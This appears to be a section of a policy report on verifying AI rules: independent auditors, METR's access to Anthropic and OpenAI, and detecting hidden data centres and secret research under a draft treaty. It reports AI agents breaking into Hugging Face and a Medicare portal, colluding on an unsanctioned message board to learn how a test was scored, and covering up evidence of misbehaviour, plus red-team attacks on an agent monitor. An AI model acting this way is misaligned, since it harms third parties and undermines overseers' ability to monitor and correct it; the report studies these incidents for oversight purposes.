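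The strongest evidence supports combining three measures: someone other than the reviewed company chooses the reviewer, the fee covers the work and does not depend on a favourable result, and a second team rechecks a random sample. Weaker evidence also supports training and rotation. The bank and aircraft cases suggest that findings should reach the regulator unedited. A government licence alone is probably not enough, since Gujarat's auditors had one. The FRONTIER Act would likewise license verifiers but leave it to the largest developers to hire them.

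Random assignment needs a pool of reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and almost 14,000 new auditors joined Italy's list. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. If only three were qualified, a yearly random draw would give a company the same reviewer as the year before a third of the time. Strict rotation would prevent that, but the company would lose a reviewer who had spent months learning its systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning reviewers for more than one year where they first have to learn a client's affairs. Seven years, the limit at nuclear plants, would span many generations of AI models.

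There are also few AI developers to review. An auditor who offended one plant in Gujarat lost one customer among hundreds, but an AI evaluator who offended one of half a dozen frontier developers could lose much of its income. A regulator could reduce this risk by paying evaluators from a central fund, financed by a levy on developers. Duflo and colleagues note that reviewers in a concentrated market may care more about their reputation, but that American experience suggests this is not enough without oversight. Having so few companies also makes a reform hard to test. If a government randomly assigned three of six developers to a new audit system that had no effect, there would still be a one in twenty chance that those three would all do better than the other three.

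The lack of a settled way to measure AI capabilities may be the hardest problem. The engineers in Gujarat could repeat a reading with the same equipment at the same chimney, but two honest teams testing an AI model may get very different results because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Paying reviewers for results that match a recheck could penalise the more skilful team for finding an ability that the other missed. Rechecks should work better for facts such as the number of chips in a data centre or the contents of a training log, so the Gujarat design suits a compute ceiling much better than a ban on a capability.

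For capabilities, a regulator could test the reviewers instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could occasionally give reviewers a model with a planted dangerous ability, as researchers did in the auditing experiments described earlier. The regulator could then use the reviewers' success rate to judge how much weight to give their reports when they find nothing, although a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

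## Outside reviewers inside AI companies

Outside reviewers have mostly entered AI companies by invitation. For several years, companies typically let a small team test a new model for a week or two before release. In 2026, reviewers also began to read internal documents, question staff and work in the companies' offices.

### Levels of access and assurance

Reviewers with black-box access, the most limited kind, use a model much as a customer does, by sending it prompts and reading the answers. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's weights and internal activity or retrain it. Neither kind shows how the company behaves, so reviewers may also need to see documents, such as records of how the company used its chips, and to interview staff. Reviewers with a continuous presence at the company can watch managers make decisions instead of reconstructing them months later.

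*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether the conclusion is good or bad for the company.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Can it reveal undeclared training? | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | No | $300,000 to $600,000 |
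| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, chip records, samples of training logs, staff interviews | No | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | Large runs, if the chip records are good enough | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, tests of hardware, inspections at short notice | Even fairly small runs | Several million dollars a year |

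At the first two levels, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch fraud, because they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. After a level 1 audit, they might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would need an audit of at least level 3 to report that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Level 4 is for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China.

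Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A company that hid a training run above a legal ceiling could therefore pass the audits they recommend for now. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if companies and governments soon invested heavily in the necessary tools. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing, but they openly acknowledge what the lower levels miss.

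### METR's access to Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has probably had deeper access to AI companies than any other outside reviewer. It has tested models since early 2023, when it examined GPT-4 and Claude. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, donors fund it and it accepts no payment for evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

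Outside reviewers have worked inside AI companies on considerably different terms. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, and each company could approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, METR could send the model prompts for ten business days (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

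Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions before publication, but without a statement to that effect, readers could not have told whether the company had removed anything.

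Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR now has access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

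Anthropic compares these embedded evaluators with resident bank examiners. Their daily work is similar, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

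### What METR found about the pace of research

The main product of this access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

METR's review of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

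Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower.

The benchmark evidence comes from a scale like the one Ho and colleagues built, which combines many test scores into a single number for each model. METR found that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, Brinsa notes that the interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data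 about equally well.

Including models from other developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the scale may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The choice of which models to include would matter under a limit on pace. If a law barred companies from improving their models more than 1.5 times as fast as in an earlier period, the estimate of 1.9 would indicate a breach but 1.4 would not.

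METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Someone who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for chips to run it, and the result may be useless. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a more worrying finding, that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

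METR also found a difference between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. Anthropic wrote in its public August Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

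The exact figure matters because Anthropic's scaling policy attaches extra duties to a related measure, whether a model could compress two years of progress into one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which nobody could have learned from the public report alone.

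### What Anthropic redacted

For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories it described in October. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

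Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's responsible scaling, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of its conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's reason has some merit, because publishing instructions for faster research would undermine any attempt to slow AI down. But almost every important fact about AI research could help a competitor, and Anthropic alone decided which ones to remove. A regulator who could read both the redacted and unredacted versions would be better able to decide.

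As a result, METR said, readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In September, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She wrote that other companies could then copy safety practices that work, and scientists who do not profit from faster AI could help set standards. Outsiders could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which is almost impossible if both publish only a verdict.

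Cotra also doubts that evaluators can verify much yet, because companies' claims about safety are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and produce new evidence. A legal limit with a defined threshold would give them a more precise claim to check, if they could see the relevant records.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check covered how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A regulator would need similar figures to enforce the cap on research compute in California's SB 27. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors do. This rule would give companies a reason to let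 uncomfortable checks go ahead.

### Investigating OpenAI's agents

METR's best-known work at OpenAI was investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated on site for six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

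METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

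Investigators who arrive after an incident know that something went wrong and roughly when. They can look for its causes in the records, which is much easier than searching a whole company for a breach that may not exist. They can also correct or confirm the company's account. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld the prompts it used. Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks a careful reader can now interpret the incident about as well as she can.

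However, an investigation of one attack cannot show how many others took place, and it depends on the records the company's systems happened to keep. In October METR warned that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. That month it also published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. METR had tested Anthropic's monitoring in a similar way in March. Both exercises were small hostile trials, and nobody has yet carried out one for a whole data centre.

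Outsiders learned of many other incidents late. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

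If OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach in June, it took about three months to tell the government, whereas New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours for reporting incidents. If it found out only later, its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system. In either case, no outsider could have investigated while the evidence was fresh.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that, according to the company, an investigation had found that the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety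 concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three said in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

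Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the main evidence is in confidential messages and OpenAI's own investigation. A company may reasonably restrict what its staff send to outsiders, even to reviewers it has invited. But employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs may now tell a reviewer less, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. An access agreement could reduce this risk by specifying in advance what staff may discuss with reviewers and forbidding retaliation against employees who follow it.

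### Who chooses, pays, publishes and acts

The table compares three of METR's reviews with the verifiers proposed in the FRONTIER Act and with a level 4 audit, which nobody can yet carry out.

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | What the reviewer may see | Who controls publication | Who can act on a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors | Model's answers and reasoning, test scores, replies from staff | Both, since Anthropic could edit and METR had to approve | Anthropic |
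| METR's acceleration assessment | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors | Internal data and about 15 staff, subject to refusals | METR, apart from Anthropic's redactions | Anthropic |
| METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, with METR's agreement | METR's donors, for its own staff | Records of the agents' conduct and reasoning | METR published the findings and its methods, but not its prompts | OpenAI |
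| FRONTIER Act verifiers | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer | Unredacted records at any time | The developer can black out sensitive passages if it gives reasons | Secretary of Commerce |
| Level 4 audit | Someone independent of the company | Someone other than the company | Everything relevant, with inspections at short notice | Redacted version for the public, full version for an oversight body | Probably governments |

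METR's arrangement is better than the FRONTIER Act's on payment but much weaker on enforcement. After METR concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold, no outsider could make the company act. Publication can still have an effect, because legislators and customers may respond, and a company may correct its work to avoid embarrassment.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and expected Anthropic to publish a revised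 report.

### Too close, too small and removable at will

Critics often say that METR is too close to the companies it reviews, is too small to check them properly, and can stay only as long as they want it there. METR's disclosures support parts of this. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had been discussing a job there and received an offer, but declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. Such conflicts will recur, because the people who can evaluate a frontier model are often the people developers most want to hire. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for anyone moving between auditors and developers, but concede that a long one might exclude too many of the few available experts.

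The team at Anthropic put in about half a year of one person's time, whereas the largest American banks each have hundreds of resident examiners. Skilled staff are probably harder to find than money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and if a level 3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing six frontier developers would cost $30 million a year. Demand for staff will soon rise because six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of December. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, also points out that access is of limited use if reviewers lack the right expertise, or if each uses different methods and nobody can compare their results.

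The risk of removal is the most serious of these problems. Studies of other industries suggest that auditors are more lenient when the audited party chooses and pays them. METR takes no fees from the companies it reviews, but they still choose whether to work with it, and it acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Refusing fees therefore does not make a reviewer fully independent, because METR values access more than it would value a fee. Outsiders cannot tell whether the risk of losing access has ever led METR to soften a finding.

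Deep access has already given METR knowledge that no outsider had before. METR compared the public and private versions of a Risk Report, saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and could ask researchers what the numbers meant. It called its access to data on AI research "unprecedented". It kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, and it published criticisms that were awkward for a company about to sell shares to the public. A more distant reviewer would have been more independent but would have learned far less.

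This is a good argument for continuing the access, but the company could still withdraw it. Anthropic currently benefits from giving METR access because investors and politicians want reassurance. If a future review were about to show that the company had broken a binding limit, its incentives would be very different. A law that guaranteed reviewers' access, or let a regulator appoint them, would protect such a review.

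### What a review can establish about a prohibited activity

If a law prohibited fully automated AI research, METR's November assessment would come close to a finding of compliance. METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the core of model training without human help. But its wording, "we understand", is weaker than a report of test results. METR did not use the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's staff and records. Researchers also described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

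The finding is good evidence of what was happening in the work METR examined, as long as staff were honest. It would be weaker evidence if a company were hiding an automated project, because interviewers can question only the people they know about. After a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR said that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

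The November assessment falls between levels 1 and 2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. The assessment lasted months and drew on internal data and interviews, but METR did not test the models or verify how Anthropic had divided its compute. Auditors at either level cannot rule out an undisclosed training run, because that would require full compute accounting.

A breach is easier to prove than compliance, and a reviewer with employee-like access is far more likely to come across the log of a prohibited training run than someone who reads only public reports. Reviewers can also compare what a company tells the public with what it tells its managers, rerun a sample of its tests, and check whether it followed its procedure before a release. A company that wanted to break a limit would have to hide the work from the reviewers and from any employee who might mention it to them.

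Even an accurate finding goes out of date quickly. Sixteen weeks after 15 July, METR published its view of the models Anthropic had on that date. Anthropic's rule requires a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successor, so the company could have gone through eight rounds of improvement in that time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions on which each finding depends, such as a particular model and its safeguards, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. Embedded evaluators could report such changes within days if the company let them stay and showed them each new model, but they would still learn nothing about a data centre the company had not disclosed.

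## Searching for undeclared AI development

Finding undeclared AI work means searching a whole country for as long as the limit lasts. A large secret training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and staff to operate it. Secret research is much harder to find because it may need only a few people and a single rack of chips.

### A draft treaty as a test case

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American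 and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. States would have 120 days to find and declare every such cluster, though according to an appendix to the draft, the smallest are expected to take until the second year.

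The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on methods for training across scattered sites. Without this ban, the limit on training would soon be obsolete. At the sixfold yearly rate of progress estimated earlier, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in about two and a half years, which 16 H100s could supply in a week. The MIRI team wants to stop the research partly because governments would otherwise have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which it considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

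### How small a data centre can hide

The table below combines the draft's estimates of training time with two assessments of how visible each size of cluster would be, one from MIRI and one from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The table assumes nobody is trying to hide the building.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power | Visible from outside | How hard to find |
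|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 100 to 130 MW | Power lines, substations, heat | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 10 MW | Large cooling plant | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 1 MW | Coolers like those on a supermarket | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with air conditioning | Difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 0.02 MW | Nothing distinctive | Very difficult |

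A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore exceed the draft's limit in less than two weeks, although it is much smaller than the clusters searchers can expect to find.

Cooling equipment is the main clue to an undeclared data centre. Ten thousand chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower beside such a small building looks odd in a satellite image. A thousand chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a hotel. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searches satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

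Electricity records are less conclusive. A 2023 estimate found that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. The MIRI team suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre.

A determined state would also try to hide the signs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce more, so a state might not need the public grid. It could disguise construction as mining and put the chips underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that even 100,000 chips could run under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, and that using several kinds of sensor together would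 make them much harder to hide. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator could also hide chips in a secret room inside a declared data centre, so inspectors checking the building would have to rule this out.

Koopmanschap and Barten give their estimates as site sizes rather than probabilities of detection, because the chance of finding a hidden site depends on how well agencies can combine their methods, and little about that is public. They conclude that searchers could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. As explained earlier, many years of searches that find nothing still cannot rule out some share of programmes, and that share includes these sites.

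### Counting the world's chips

Governments could also track where each chip goes. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a declared building. Chips already in use are harder to track.

Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of all the chips. To find buildings in the United States, it uses land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and images of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*. Permits would not help it find a data centre that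 a government wanted to hide, because the government would not publish them.

Smuggling makes the count less reliable. The MIRI team wrote in 2025 that smugglers had probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, despite American export controls. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled into China. Huang said the company had complied with the controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising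 Senate grilling*, 2026).

If the largest seller of AI chips cannot locate all the chips it has sold, a treaty body starting from its sales records could not either. Those records show a chip's first buyer, but the chip may since have passed through several intermediaries. Even an inventory that accounted for 99 per cent of the world's AI chips would miss about 200,000, enough for twenty hidden clusters of 10,000 each.

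Even a perfect inventory would not show who is using the chips. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A treaty body would need the customer records of companies that rent out chips as well as a list of their buildings.

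Location checks, which estimate a chip's position from how quickly it responds to a signal, could help keep an inventory current. But existing chips would need new firmware, and the MIRI team points out that owners can decline to install it. Manufacturers could bundle it with essential security updates, which would probably work on ordinary businesses but not on a government with a secret programme. A chip that stops responding might be in a hidden data centre or broken. The draft therefore counts broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and suggests that governments buy them so that nobody can repair them in secret.

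If inspectors controlled all new production, a violator could not replace hidden AI chips as they wore out, typically within a few years. The danger from existing stocks would therefore be greatest soon after a limit began, unless secret research made the surviving chips more productive.

### What researchers can discover with eight chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing such research takes. It lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware.

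About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Capping total operations at about 10^21 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would also have allowed about half. MIRI's draft would not require anyone to declare a cluster of eight H100s, so about half of these innovations could have come from laboratories that inspectors had no duty to visit.

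The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, is an example. Its inventors used one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, which papers seldom report, and later trials that confirmed an idea at a larger scale. They also exclude discoveries that companies have kept secret. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully than the ones he studied. He counted every innovation equally, so half of the innovations may have produced much more or much less than half of the progress.

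The amount of hardware used to develop these innovations roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which would make secret research easier to find than it is now, though still not easy. Researchers also need larger trials because many ideas that work in small models fail in big ones. Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, cites research showing that several of the most important innovations have different effects at different scales. A secret laboratory with eight chips could collect promising ideas but wouldn't know which of them would improve a frontier model.

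Applying the ideas takes still more chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) presents DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that better algorithms can partly make up for restricted hardware. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train it, compared with 30.8 million for a similar Llama model on better chips, though some observers doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even 2.8 million chip-hours would occupy about 1,300 chips for 90 days. To train such a model, a secret laboratory would have to build a much larger hidden cluster or take its methods to a declared one, and either step would give inspectors another chance to catch it.

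### Whistleblowers and interviews

In 2026 Scher catalogued 28 tools for checking compliance with a ban on AI research. Eight concern secret projects, and he puts whistleblowers at the top of that list. Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't, such as the purpose of a building or the existence of a five-person team.

He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body could not rely on penalties from a state that denied everything, so its members would have to pay the rewards themselves. The MIRI draft instead offers protection, requiring states to cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, give whistleblowers and their families asylum, and provide documents for safe travel. The MIRI team worries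 that cash rewards might look like paying people to betray their countries.

The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 100 people then has a 63 per cent chance of exposure within the year, and one with ten people has less than a 10 per cent chance. In practice the chances are not independent, because fear or patriotism can keep everyone quiet at once, as may have happened in Iraq's nuclear programme. A whistleblower scheme would probably work best where staff already worry about what they are building and can get their families out of the country.

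Inspectors can interview people who have not come forward. The MIRI team estimates that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that the main AI conferences draw about 70,000 attendees, so inspectors could keep in touch with a large share of the people able to advance the field. They could look for contradictions between colleagues' accounts, or for an expert who has left a well-paid job without a clear explanation. Inspectors would miss anyone who learned the field later or never published.

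A witness may also be unhelpful without telling a provable lie. Two days before his Senate hearing, Huang answered questions from House investigators for more than 11 hours. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' summary in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The head of a large company may not know many details, and an interviewer without documents can't tell ignorance from evasion. Scher proposes research into better lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

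An official from the researcher's own country might attend the interview to prevent mistreatment. If that country was running the secret project, the researcher would then have to expose it in front of one of its own officials.

### Intelligence and international warrants

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and follow payments for chips or staff. These methods are most useful when the agencies already have a suspect. To find an unknown project, they have to look for unusual patterns. Scher expects AI research to be harder to spot than past weapons programmes because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

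Published science can also provide clues. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project partly because American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. Under a worldwide ban, a halt in publication would no longer be a clue, because law-abiding researchers would stop publishing too.

An agency may not want to share a suspicion, because doing so could expose a source. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would therefore not have to reveal how their agencies knew something. Each would run its own verification effort and receive everything the treaty's technical body learned.

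Inspectors could then search a suspected site for chips, notes and computer files. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search can find evidence of a banned project even if the chips are gone. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, should approve each search, to guard against both lenient local police and overreaching foreigners. But a warrant requires a specific place and a reason to suspect it, so a search can confirm a tip but will seldom reveal a project that nobody already suspected.

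The draft treaty would require a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile check people and vehicles leaving the site. But the treaty has a serious weakness in that each inspection would first need the consensus of an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, blocking an inspection takes three quarters of its executive council. A veto under the draft treaty would leave the site unsearched, but it would at least alert the other government, which could respond by leaving the treaty.

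### Methods of unknown origin

Inspectors could also catch secret research when someone tries to use the results. Most large clusters would be monitored, so a hidden laboratory might train its improved model on one of them. Scher proposes that software examine the code for every large declared run and flag any relevant method that was not known before the ban. The laboratory would then have to explain where the method came from.

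This check does not require anyone to find the laboratory, and it covers the larger trials that many ideas need. With an approved list like the one in the draft treaty, inspectors could reject any unlisted method without establishing its origin. The main limitation is that a project with enough hidden chips could train on those and never submit any code. Inspectors might also miss improvements in the training data, which are harder to recognise than a new algorithm.

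Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut worldwide effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's progress would take ten years or more. Progress might slow much less if the people who stopped had been duplicating one another's work, or if AI replaced them.

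### When AI does the research

Many of these search tools depend on people. Staff can report a project or confide in a friend, and others may notice their absence from normal life. IFP, an American think tank, concluded in August 2026 that the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but it was less certain how much this would speed up AI progress. Once AI can do the research without human help, a secret project will need chips and the weights of a capable model but few, if any, human researchers.

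In the earlier example, cutting a project from 100 people to five would reduce the chance that somebody reports it in a given year from 63 per cent to about 5 per cent. The five might also be security officers chosen for their loyalty rather than scientists with doubts about the project. Interviews with known researchers would reveal nothing, because none of them would be involved.

Automated researchers need computing power to run, as well as for their experiments, so a project that used them would need a larger cluster. But Scher notes that running a model takes relatively few chips, and that small models can run on consumer hardware. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, and that the problem will get worse if AI becomes good at research before an agreement starts.

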